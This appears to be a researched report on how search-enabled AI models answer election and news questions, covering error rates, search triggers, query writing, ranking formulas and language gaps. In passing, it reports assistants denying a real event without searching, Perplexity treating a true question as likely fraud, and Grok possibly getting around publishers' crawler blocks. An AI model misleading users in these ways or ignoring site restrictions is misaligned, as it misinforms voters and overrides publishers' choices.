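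Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that, of the answers about elections, nearly 36% contained a factual error and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

Most of the other tests also allow more than one error rate:

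| Test | Narrower count | Broader count |
|---|---|---|
| Proof News, January 2024 | 51%: a majority of raters found the answer inaccurate | 63%: at least one rater did |
| States United, ChatGPT on governors, early 2026 | 0%: factual errors | 88.9%: incomplete lists |
| Demos, March 2026 | 8.75%: entirely wrong | 34.1%: any factual error |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | 36%: any factual error | 90%: failed on accuracy, bias or sources |
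| De la Fuente and colleagues, English, June 2026 | 12%: outdated or wrong | 29%: incomplete, outdated or wrong |
| Schaul and Duncan, published October 2026 | 11%: wrong district | 59%: wrong district or none |

Which column is more useful depends on the reader. A voter deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how often such answers are false. A candidate whom ChatGPT leaves off its list may care more about omissions, since voters who rely on the list will not learn that the candidate is running.

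News coverage can blur the difference between leaving out information and getting it wrong. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026), a Futurism article about the *Post*'s test, says in its summary that chatbots are "getting basic information wrong" at rates as high as 48%. But that figure is the share of guides that named no district; about 11% named a wrong one.

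The tests also treated missing information differently. If an answer about registering in Ohio leaves out the deadline, States United's accuracy score doesn't change, while ISD researchers could mark the answer incomplete. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between a 0% error rate in the States United test and the 29% of English answers that fell short in the ISD test. ISD's questions were also harder, because more than half concerned laws, procedures or recent changes specific to one state.

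The assistants' rankings differ between tests. Grok made the fewest errors of the four services with published rates in the Scottish test, but scored 23 points below GPT-5.5 in the ISD test. Claude was more consistent, doing poorly in both the ISD and *Post* tests, although companies update their models often and the two tests may have used different versions. A test that counts only false statements also favors assistants that decline to answer, as ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity did on addresses.

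### Assistants compared with ordinary search

All these tests compare assistants with a correct and complete answer. Many voters would not find one on their own either, since a person using a search engine can also open an old candidate list or misread a rule. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, said that most voters are unlikely to spend hours in a county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have advised voters to search the internet, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. He would still prefer tools that draw on a verified database.

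In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, describes randomised trials comparing chatbots with search engines. The 2,858 UK participants first rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of the topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again.

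Participants came to believe more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, by almost exactly the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. This held for all four topics, even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. An assistant can therefore make some mistakes and still leave people better informed, at least about subjects with plenty of good sources.

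This result may not hold for a regional election. The trials tested national issues covered by thousands of pages, so correct pages can easily outweigh an error on one. A voter asking about District 4 of a county council may find one correct page or none, and a single wrong name is enough to mislead them. Participants also used a few models in short sessions, and AISI notes that newer models may behave differently.

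Unlike the British trials, a trial at the University of Maryland covers voting and registration procedures in a single county, so it addresses the gap more directly. The researchers planned to randomly assign residents of Montgomery County, Maryland, to either use an election chatbot called VIOLETS or search for official election information during the November 2026 midterms. A control group would answer questions unrelated to elections.

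Chatbots are becoming harder to compare with ordinary web search, because many voters who use a search engine now get an AI answer above the list of links. States United cites a Pew Research Center finding that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above their search results.

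## Deciding whether to search and what to search for

Before an assistant can read the right page, it has to recognise that a question needs a search and write a query that matches the page.

### What triggers a search

Models such as Claude and Gemini choose when to search, but Anthropic lets developers encourage or discourage searching through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, but users can also select search themselves, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*.

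Other systems score or classify the question first. In late 2024, Google offered developers a feature called dynamic retrieval, in which Gemini gave each prompt a score from 0 to 1 and searched only if the score was above a threshold. The threshold was 0.3 by default, but developers could set it to 0 to search every time or to 1 to turn search off.

Adaptive-RAG, an earlier system described in *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses a separate classifier to decide whether a question needs no search, one search or several, based on the question's complexity. Complexity is a poor guide for local elections because a model can't answer even a simple question like "Who is standing in my district?" from memory.

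A company can also set a fixed rule for certain topics. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that directs Claude.ai users to a non-partisan voter service when they ask about voter registration, polling places or election dates. ChatGPT similarly shows voting information from Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). These rules work even if the model doesn't notice that it needs fresh information. But they mostly cover voting procedures and results, so a question about candidates for a county council probably still depends on an ordinary search.

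Anthropic also measured how often its models searched when asked about the 2026 midterms. It wrote more than 200 prompts, each in three versions, on topics such as candidates, voting procedures and election dates. In results published in April 2026, Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. The three prompts Anthropic published as examples all name the 2026 midterms, which makes the need for recent information obvious. The test also didn't measure whether the answers were correct. Two months later, Sonnet 4.6 gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of ordinary English questions in the ISD test, also with search switched on.

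### Why an assistant may not search

Searching costs money and delays the answer. Anthropic charges developers $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of having the model read the results. The results stay in the conversation, so they add to the cost of later messages. Lin and colleagues add that searching can expose a model to unreliable or malicious pages and leak sensitive data.

Some systems therefore search the web only when the model seems unable to answer correctly without it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which a model assesses its confidence and searches if it finds a gap in its knowledge. These methods produced more accurate answers than systems that always fetch a fixed number of passages.

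But a model may not recognize an outdated fact as a gap in its knowledge, because its confidence may not indicate which facts have changed, as Elbadry and colleagues found with small open models.

Companies can use the system prompt to warn a model about its cutoff. Suzgun and colleagues compared the published prompts for Claude and Grok. Claude's gave a cutoff date and told the model to warn users that its information might be out of date and to suggest turning on web search. Grok's stated: "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." The Grok 4 model they tested had a November 2024 cutoff, so it could only have learned about later events by searching. Even so, it scored higher than Claude in the BBC test. The researchers could not separate the effect of the prompts from differences in training and search tools.

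### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants about the capture, and some denied it. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen." *Wired* called such answers "expected behavior", because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024.

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disputed that explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. It argued that failing to search on a plain question about current events is a product defect when the company advertises live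 search.

The comparison uses two answers from different days, so it doesn't show what changed. OpenAI may have adjusted the product in between, or the same question might sometimes have triggered a search on the first day too. Companies do not disclose how their products decide whether to search.

Perplexity, which also promises real-time results, gave a different explanation for its wrong answer. A spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center inferred that the system then devoted less computing power to the question and may have relied on old data. Perplexity's answer also suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation.

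A voter could get a similar reply about a candidate who filed last week. Anyone who doubted ChatGPT about Maduro could check almost any news site, but a late change in a county race may appear only on the clerk's website.

### Answers without citations

Only about a third of the uncited answers to ordinary questions in ISD's test were complete, and de la Fuente and colleagues think the models had probably not searched when they gave no citations. In Spanish, fewer than one in ten uncited answers were complete, compared with 55% of all Spanish answers.

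A missing citation is only indirect evidence that a model didn't search, because it can search and then leave out its sources. In the BBC test, Suzgun and colleagues told the models to cite any sources they had consulted, but Gemini 3 Pro still gave no web address in about 15% of its answers. ISD's software recorded whether five of its six models had searched, but the published analysis groups answers by their citations, so it doesn't show how accuracy differed between answers with and without a search.

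Some questions may not need a search. When ISD's prompts contained false or misleading claims, about one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with roughly 3% of English ones. Yet the models rejected the claims almost as often in Spanish (89% of answers) as in English (91%). They could probably reject well-known claims about past elections from training alone, but training wouldn't cover a registration deadline that changed last month.

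### Training models to search when they need to

Developers can reward a model for correct answers and let it learn from that when to search. Lin and colleagues found that Search-R1, a model trained this way, searched on every question in one test, although it could have answered about 28% of them from memory.

Penalising searches made models search too little. In one version, a wrong answer scored 0 and a correct answer scored 1 minus 0.05 for each search. Although this penalty was small, models learned to skip searches they needed. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 33.2% accuracy when trained with this penalty, compared with 38.1% when trained with Search-R1's method.

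AdaSearch, the researchers' own method, first trains a model to answer questions both with and without search. The model then answers each training question several times from memory. If at least half of its answers are correct, the researchers label the question as needing no search. Finally, they train the model to reason about each question and predict its label. The same 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.0% with this method. AdaSearch also cut unnecessary searches by 34–38% compared with Search-R1.

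The model still skipped many searches it needed. When it answered from memory, it was right only about 45% of the time. Lin and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so larger commercial models may do much better. But the labels reflect what the model could answer correctly during training, so if a fact changes later, the model may still answer from memory. A larger model wouldn't necessarily fix this.

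Newer methods also train models to decide what to do after each search. *From Search to Decision* (2026) lists the options as searching further, rewording the query, checking a result, switching sources or stopping. But more searches do not always mean better evidence. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that models searched much more when given a noisy collection of pages than when given an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia.

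### Turning a question into queries

Assistants usually rewrite a question before sending it to a search engine. Microsoft Copilot picks out the terms that would benefit from a search and sends Bing a query of a few words. In OpenAI's example, a question about the latest cancer drugs that target CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reading the first results, ChatGPT may send a narrower query about one of the drugs.

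Adding the year to a search query helps only if the model has the year right. In ISD's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in three. A model that makes this mistake before searching could put the wrong year in its query.

Adding the place can be harder. ChatGPT can estimate a user's country, state or city from their internet connection, but a VPN can make the estimate wrong by routing traffic through another location. Users can also share their device's location, though this is off by default. If results show the wrong area, OpenAI suggests adding a city, neighbourhood or postal code to the question. A postal code can cover parts of two council districts, so naming the district helps more.

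In the fictional Alder County, small differences between queries could lead to different elections:

| Query | Possible top result | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alder County Council District 4 candidates | Results of the 2022 race | Hale and Moss |
| Alder County Council candidates 2026 | An article about a crowded race in District 2 | Candidates from the wrong district |
| District 4 candidates 2026 | A page about the 4th congressional district | Candidates for Congress |
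| Alder County Council District 4 candidates 2026 | The clerk's list or the January article | The correct four names, or Brandt, Hale and Dunn |

Only the last query describes the right election, and even that one matches both the clerk's current list and the newspaper's old one.

Some questions need more than one query, and Google lets Gemini write several for a single prompt. One of ISD's prompts asked for both the date of Arizona's 2026 primary and the deadline to register. A single query might return a page with only one of those dates, and the model could fill in the other from memory. Other questions need queries in sequence, such as listing the candidates for an address, where an assistant has to find the district before it can search for the race.

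The assistant also has to choose which language to search in. For a Spanish speaker in Arizona, an English query might return more official pages, but a poor translation could lead to the wrong ones. In the Spanish answers ISD examined, literal translations sometimes confused voting locations with county election offices. Searching in English can also miss local reporting, as happened with many of the Hindi questions in the BBC test.

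### Questions that contain a mistake

A query can repeat a mistake from the user's question. Suppose the Alder County voter asks what Dunn has promised for District 4, not knowing that Dunn has withdrawn. A query with Dunn's name will tend to return pages from before the withdrawal. The assistant may then summarise Dunn's promises without mentioning that Dunn is no longer running.

Suzgun and colleagues tested how assistants handle questions built on a mistaken assumption. They used US and Canadian news from four days and changed one detail in each question, such as who did something or when. Four models each answered 100 altered questions, with "Insufficient information to answer" as a sixth option. They scored 88–96% on the standard questions and 19–70% on the altered ones. Random guessing would score about 17%.

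| Model | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Noticing a false premise did not guarantee a correct answer. Claude noticed far more of the false premises than Grok 4 did, but answered fewer questions correctly. The researchers think Grok 4's searches often found the right information even when it did not notice the false premise. With only four models, it is hard to say how closely noticing false premises is related to answering correctly.

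One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave a figure of 53% but attributed it to another group, the Center for Progressive Reform. Because 53% was one of the options, a model could find the right number and still accept the question's incorrect claim about its source.

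The scoring makes the results harder to interpret. Suzgun and colleagues sometimes describe a correct response as rejecting the premise or recovering the true facts, and sometimes as declining to answer. If only declining counted, a model that explained who really produced the 53% figure and then chose 53% as its answer would be marked wrong, even though its explanation would help a user.

The researchers call the test suggestive rather than a measure of everyday use. It covered only English questions from four days, and they created all the false premises in the same way. Real users' mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The models in ISD's test did much better at rejecting false claims, but most of those models were newer, and many of the claims were already well known.

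Search results can make a false premise look true. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* found that models almost always declined to answer unanswerable questions when all the evidence they retrieved was negative. They declined much less often when most of the evidence seemed to support an answer. A search about a council seat that isn't up for election this year could easily return several pages about the last race for it.

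An assistant needs to check a question's premise with a search, and the query should not assume the premise is true. For the question about Dunn, it could first search for "Alder County Council District 4 candidates 2026" and check whether Dunn is on the list. Making assistants more sceptical of users would not solve the problem, because the people who asked about Maduro's capture were right.

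## How ranking decides which pages the model reads

Most search systems use two stages to choose the few pages that a model reads. A fast method picks perhaps a hundred candidates from the whole index, and a slower one ranks them. Search companies keep their full formulas secret, but the basic methods are well known.

### How a search engine scores a page

Keyword scoring favours pages that contain the words in the query. The standard formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s. It calculates a score for each query word and adds the scores up:

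word score = IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word appears on the page, L is the page's length and A is the average length of pages in the index. N is the number of pages in the index, and n is the number that contain the word. Engineers set k₁ and b, often to 1.2 and 0.75.

IDF, or inverse document frequency, makes rare words count for more. If "Alder" appears on 200 of a million pages and "candidates" on 50,000, their IDFs are about 8.5 and 3.0, so "Alder" counts nearly three times as much.

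The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition and adjusts for page length. On a page of average length, one mention multiplies the IDF by 1 and ten mentions multiply it by 1.96, and the multiplier can never exceed 2.2. On a page ten times the average length, one mention multiplies the IDF by only 0.21. If the Alder County clerk puts every district in one long table, the row about District 4 adds little to the page's score.

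BM25 also misses synonyms. If the clerk's page says "nominees" throughout, the word "candidates" in the query adds nothing. Embedding similarity can fix this. A model converts the query and each page into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search engine then compares the lists, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

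Here q is the query's list and d is the page's. A score of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

Embeddings are poor at telling old pages from new ones, because a list of candidates for 2022 means almost the same as one for 2026. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (Grofsky, 2025) reports an extreme case in a set of artificial security logs. All 301 records relevant to one query had similarity scores between 0.692 and 0.697, so the scores were almost no help in finding the newest.

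A re-ranker then reads the query together with the candidate pages, which is too slow for a whole index but practical for a hundred pages. Some re-rankers score one page at a time, while others are language models that read several passages and return them in order of relevance. A good re-ranker can detect that a page covers District 14 instead of District 4, a difference that keyword and embedding scores can easily miss.

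Web search engines also use signals that don't depend on the query. One is authority, which they estimate partly from links. Google's original method, PageRank, gave a page a higher score if many pages linked to it, especially if those pages had high scores themselves. Another signal is freshness. A simple version halves a page's freshness score after a fixed number of days, called the half-life:

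freshness = 0.5^(age in days / half-life)

### Measuring whether the right page gets through

Recall at k measures how many of the relevant pages reach the top k results:

recall at k = relevant pages in the top k / all relevant pages

If the clerk's list is the only page that names all four candidates, recall at 5 is 1 when that list is in the top five results and 0 when it isn't. Researchers average this score over many questions.

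Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, also takes the order into account. Each result has a relevance grade, often just 1 or 0, and results further down count for less:

DCG at k = grade₁ / log₂(2) + grade₂ / log₂(3) + … + gradeₖ / log₂(k + 1)

nDCG at k = DCG at k / the highest DCG at k that any order could give

When only one page is relevant, nDCG is 1 if that page comes first, 0.5 if it comes third, 0.39 if it comes fifth and 0 if it falls outside the top k. The exact order matters a lot to a person who clicks only the first link, but less to a model that reads all k pages.

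A model can't take a fact from a page it never reads. It can still answer correctly if it learned the fact in training, works it out from other pages or guesses well. When one page holds the answer, accuracy therefore depends on recall in this way:

accuracy = recall × accuracy with the page + (1 − recall) × accuracy without it

A model can almost never correctly answer questions about a candidate who filed last week unless search gives it the right page. If search does so for 60% of questions and the model reads the page correctly 95% of the time, its accuracy is 57%. Eliminating misreadings would raise accuracy to 60%, while finding the right page for 80% of questions would raise it to 76%.

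### How much weight to give freshness

In a made-up example, a search engine gives every page a relevance score and a link score between 0 and 1. It averages the two and mixes in freshness with a weight w:

score = (1 − w) × (relevance + links) / 2 + w × freshness

The ranking uses a half-life of 14 days. One voter in Alder County asks who is standing in District 4, and another asks when postal ballots are due. The county's official page on postal ballots is two years old but still correct. Yesterday a news site rewrote an old story and published it with the wrong deadline.

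| Question | Page | Relevance | Links | Age | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 0.23 | Score, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2022 results | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4 years | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Candidates | Clerk's new list | 0.9 | 0.4 | 7 days | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Postal ballots | Official rule | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 years | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Postal ballots | Rewritten news item | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 day | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

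Without a freshness term, the 2022 results outrank the clerk's list, because many sites have linked to the results and few have linked to the list, which is only a week old. A freshness weight of 0.4 puts the clerk's list first but also ranks the rewritten news item above the official rule. Only weights between about 0.22 and 0.24 put the right page first for both questions. A search engine could use a different weight for each question, but it would first have to identify which facts are likely to have changed.

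### Experiments with freshness

Re-rankers often prefer outdated passages. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with 51 dated passages, mostly from old and new versions of Wikipedia articles, and only one passage gave the current answer. Of the wrong passages that re-rankers placed above the right one, 84–98% were outdated. The rest came from the current version of the article but didn't answer the question. The outdated share depends partly on how many of the wrong passages were outdated to begin with.

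The wording of the question also affected the rankings. The researchers asked each question once with a phrase such as "most recent" and once in the present tense alone, as a voter might ask "Who is standing in my district?" They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 100 when every relevant passage ranks above every irrelevant one. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, the best re-ranker on the explicit questions, scored 66.3 on those and 58.5 on the present-tense ones. Several other re-rankers did slightly better without the explicit phrase.

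An and colleagues then compared ways of making a re-ranker give more weight to dates, and found the same conflict as in the Alder County example. TempRALM, a method that adds a time score to the relevance score, raised mean average precision on changing facts from 62.4 to 77.8. On questions where recency didn't matter, it lowered the score from 60.9 to 40.3. The researchers had given the passages for those questions random dates, so favouring newer ones could not help. On the real web, a page's date is usually at least some evidence of whether a rule is still in force, so the drop might be smaller.

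Better instructions avoided most of the loss. The researchers had a language model examine the re-ranker's mistakes and rewrite its instructions over several rounds. The re-ranker scored 79.2 on changing facts and 59.4 on the other questions with one of the resulting instructions. Additional training also worked, with scores of 76.3 and 61.5. A re-ranker that reads the question can apparently learn when dates matter, which a fixed freshness weight can't do.

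Language models can also give too much weight to a date. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models from 2023 and 2024 rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries. They then added false publication dates, from the oldest on the top passage to the newest on the bottom one, and had the models rank the passages again. The average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places.

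The average effect was small compared with a complete reversal, which would have moved the top ten forward by 90 years. Some of it may also be noise, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and any reshuffling would have made it look newer. A second test avoids this problem. Fang and colleagues took pairs of passages that people had judged equally relevant and gave an old date to the one a model preferred and a new date to the other. In the worst case, the model switched its preference about 25% of the time.

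These results are compatible with *FRESCO*. A recent date can make one passage rank above similar ones, but an older passage that discusses the subject at length may still rank higher. Both problems affect local elections. The clerk's notice may be short and dry compared with a long article about the last race. And fixing a typo in an old news story can reset its "last updated" date, which makes the story look new.

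If a search system applies a freshness score only when re-ranking results, it may already have excluded the newest page. Grofsky searched 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities for the newest record on each of five topics. For four topics, that record was not among the 50 most similar to the query, so re-ranking those 50 could not have found it. When Grofsky applied the freshness score to all 4,500 records, the newest relevant one reached the top ten for two topics, or three with a heavier weight on freshness. With the heavier weight, however, only 68% of the records in the top ten were relevant, compared with 84% when ranking by similarity alone.

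Five queries are too few to estimate how often this happens on the web. The best settings also varied. In a collection of about 850,000 login records, the default 14-day half-life failed, but a three-day half-life with more weight on freshness worked. A half-life that suits the week after filing closes could be far too short for a county's permanent election rules.

### Why reading more pages is not a complete answer

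Giving the model more pages raises recall, but it also adds more that look right and aren't. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites earlier research in which distracting passages made answers worse but random ones did not.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) measured the effect on small models. Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer 52.5% of the time when it read only the passage that contained it, but 24.5% of the time when 19 similar passages without the answer were added. Replacing 15 of those 19 with passages much less similar to the question raised the score to 30.5%. Similarity therefore explains some of the loss, but most of it remained. Either the four remaining similar passages caused much of that loss, or a small model struggles with 20 passages of any kind.

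In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o also found a target fact less often when similar facts surrounded it, though each setting had only ten trials. Newer models probably do better, since even a small open model did well with ten search results in the test by Walters and colleagues.

In Alder County, an assistant that reads three pages might miss the clerk's list. One that reads 20 would be more likely to find it, along with the 2022 results, the January article and perhaps several copies of that article. It would then have to choose which of the conflicting pages to rely on.

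### What went wrong in 1,497 answers

The BBC news test offers the most detailed breakdown of where commercial assistants fail. Suzgun and colleagues sorted all 1,497 wrong answers into eight types:

| Type of error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: found nothing that contained the fact | 581 | 38.8% |
| Source divergence: used a page on the topic with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
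| Answer formatting: found the fact but gave a malformed answer | 137 | 9.2% |
| Own reasoning or training overrode the evidence | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
| Misread a correct source | 49 | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Dropped or misapplied a qualifier | 23 | 1.5% |

Retrieval failure and source divergence together account for 71.5% of the errors, or 8.5% of all 12,600 answers. Misreading a correct source accounts for 0.4% of all answers. Improving search would therefore probably prevent more errors than improving how the model reads sources, at least on questions like these.

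The breakdown mostly reflects the weaker models, because the accuracy scores imply that GPT-4o mini made about 43% of the errors and GPT-5 another 21%. Stronger models can fail differently. In 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, the model's own reasoning or training overrode the evidence, compared with 5.8–9.7% for the other models.

The three AI judges agreed unanimously on 54.5% of the errors and two to one on another 36.1%. In the remaining 141 cases all three disagreed, and a fixed order of priority decided the label. No person checked a sample of the labels. Gemini 3 Pro was both a judge and one of the assistants in the test. The paper names the other two judges as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 in one place and as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in another.

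The types also don't separate the search engine's faults from the model's. The model writes the query and often chooses which results to open, so a "retrieval failure" can start with a query that leaves out the year. Retrieval failure and source divergence also overlap. Suzgun and colleagues describe Russian cases in which an assistant found a different story about the same person and answered from it, yet they discuss these under retrieval failure. If an assistant mistakes the date of a decree for the date of the vote before it, the error may be counted as source divergence, so the 1.8% for date errors is probably too low.

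### How source divergence happens

Suzgun and colleagues found three forms of source divergence. The assistant may use a page in another language, as often happened with the Hindi questions. It may use a page on the right topic but about a different group, period or category, such as crude oil imports instead of all imports. It may also fail to find what a particular person said when asked about it, and give a figure from general knowledge of the subject instead.

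One question was how much tariff revenue the United States had collected the year before. The answer in the BBC article was $240 billion. Gemini 3 Pro found figures of $240 billion, $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion, and chose $320 billion. One of its sources for that number covered both customs and excise duties, and another gave an annualised rate. The sources may all have been accurate, but they measured different things.

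An election question can go wrong in the same way. If a voter asks who is on the ballot in November and the assistant reads an accurate list of everyone who ran in the primary, it can copy the names correctly and still give the wrong answer.

Some of these errors may not be errors, because the researchers marked answers against the BBC article. The BBC reported that 125 million people watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl. Gemini 3 Pro answered 135 million, based on other news reports, and was marked wrong. It had also found that the game averaged 124.9 million viewers, so the BBC may have reported the game's audience as the show's. A list of candidates is easier to mark, because the election office's list is authoritative.

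### Pages that are missing before ranking begins

A search engine can only rank pages it can use. Many publishers restrict AI companies through robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of a site automated programs called crawlers may visit, though compliance is voluntary.

The BBC blocks several AI companies' crawlers. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The researchers suspect that Grok's rate reflects looser compliance with the restrictions more than better search. They cite a security company's report that one request to Grok to open a page led to 16 visits from 12 IP addresses, none of which identified itself as Grok. Since every question came from a BBC article, access to the BBC may have given Grok an advantage.

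A British test showed a similar split. *Revealed* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), describes how four AI tools answered 100 news queries. The test took place in October and November 2025, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, while Perplexity cited it in 36% of its answers and Google's AI Overviews in 52.5%.

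OpenAI told City AM, in *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, that it respects the BBC's decision to keep its content out of ChatGPT's answers. Perplexity says that it follows robots.txt and has changed its agreements with the outside crawlers it works with so that they do too. The internet company Cloudflare had accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around blocks.

Licensing deals can give AI companies access to pages that are otherwise blocked. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that some news sites blocked every popular AI crawler except the one run by a company they had a deal with. The *Guardian*, which has a deal with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, while the *Telegraph* appeared in 4%. The deal may not be the whole reason, because the *Guardian* was also Gemini's most common source, at 53%. IPPR warned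 that small and local outlets are less likely to get such deals.

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about 75% of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI-related crawler at some point. Some companies use separate crawlers for training and search, so a site that blocks only the training crawler can still appear in answers. Blocking may also leave a less reliable mix of pages. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 61.3% of reputable news sites named at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with 12.3% of misinformation sites. Paywalls may be less of a barrier, since Bridgman and Owen found that models with web search cited paywalled Canadian articles directly.

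Google builds AI Overviews from its ordinary search index, so for years a site could stay out of them only by hiding its pages or text snippets from Google Search, which reduced its traffic. On 3 June 2026, the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, ordered Google to let publishers opt out. Google made the setting available worldwide on 31 August and said that using it would not affect a site's position in ordinary search.

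In *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, Liu (2026) looked at 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers and found that almost none had left AI Overviews, which still cited more than 99.5% of them a week later. In a larger sample of US search results, the share of sites that ranked in the top ten but received no citations had not risen by mid-November. Liu suggests that sites stay because citations bring some visitors and a competitor would replace any site that left. Crawler blocking therefore probably removes far fewer pages from AI Overviews than from ChatGPT.

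Blocking matters more for a county council race, because only one local newspaper may cover it. If that paper blocks the assistant's crawler, there may be no other report to rank. A site can also start blocking without much thought. Liu found that nearly two thirds of the sites that blocked Google's AI training crawler, about 9,200 of them, did so through a Cloudflare feature that blocks a list of AI crawlers with one click.

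## Smaller languages and thinly covered places

Assistants tend to do worse in smaller languages and on places that few people write about. This has three possible causes, each with a different remedy. There may be few pages on the topic, in which case someone has to publish the fact before an assistant can find it. The search engine may not have indexed the pages that exist, or may fail to match them to the question. Or the model may read, reason or write less well in the language, even when it has the right page.

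A failed search and a mistake in writing the answer can produce the same error. Suppose the Alder County clerk publishes the candidate list only in English, and a voter asks in Spanish who is running. If the answer leaves out one candidate, Ruiz, the voter can't tell whether the search missed the list or the model dropped the name while writing in Spanish.

### The Hindi gap in the BBC test

Every model in the BBC news test did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other services.

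| Model | Hindi | Average of the other five | Hindi error rate relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 96.7% | 3.0 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.0% | 94.9% | 2.3 times |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 96.9% | 4.5 times |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 92.1% | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5 | 75.4% | 86.9% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.6% | 71.9% | 1.6 times |

GPT-4o mini lost the most percentage points, but Grok 4's error rate rose the most in relative terms, from about one in every 32 questions on the other services to one in every seven in Hindi.

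Suzgun and colleagues think the problem lies mainly in search, because the models write fluent Hindi and reason well in it. GPT-5 scored similarly in Hindi and English without search, which supports this view. The assistants' citations also support it. English Wikipedia received 3.1% of the citations in answers to Hindi questions, more than any Hindi-language outlet. The Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak received 2.2%. But these shares are small, and all the Hindi outlets together may have received more citations than English Wikipedia.

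One example of source divergence across languages was a question about what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language maritime sources give 10–12%. GPT-5 answered 10%, citing an English-language industry website. Models from all four companies made similar substitutions, which suggests that their search systems share a weakness.

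The two figures may cover different periods or groups of mariners, so the example does not show which is more accurate.

### Other explanations for the Hindi gap

More of the Hindi questions were about local events, transport and education, because BBC Hindi publishes more stories on these topics. The models did worse on them in every language. When the researchers compared questions on the same topic, the gap shrank but did not disappear. On education stories, for example, the models still did worse in Hindi than in the other languages.

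The researchers also sent every query from servers in the United States. Search engines tailor results to the user's location, so a Hindi query sent from the US may return more English pages than the same query sent from India. The Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish queries came from US servers too, so location could explain the gap only if it affects Hindi results more. That is possible, because India's large English-language press could crowd out Hindi pages. Repeating the test from servers in India would help to settle this.

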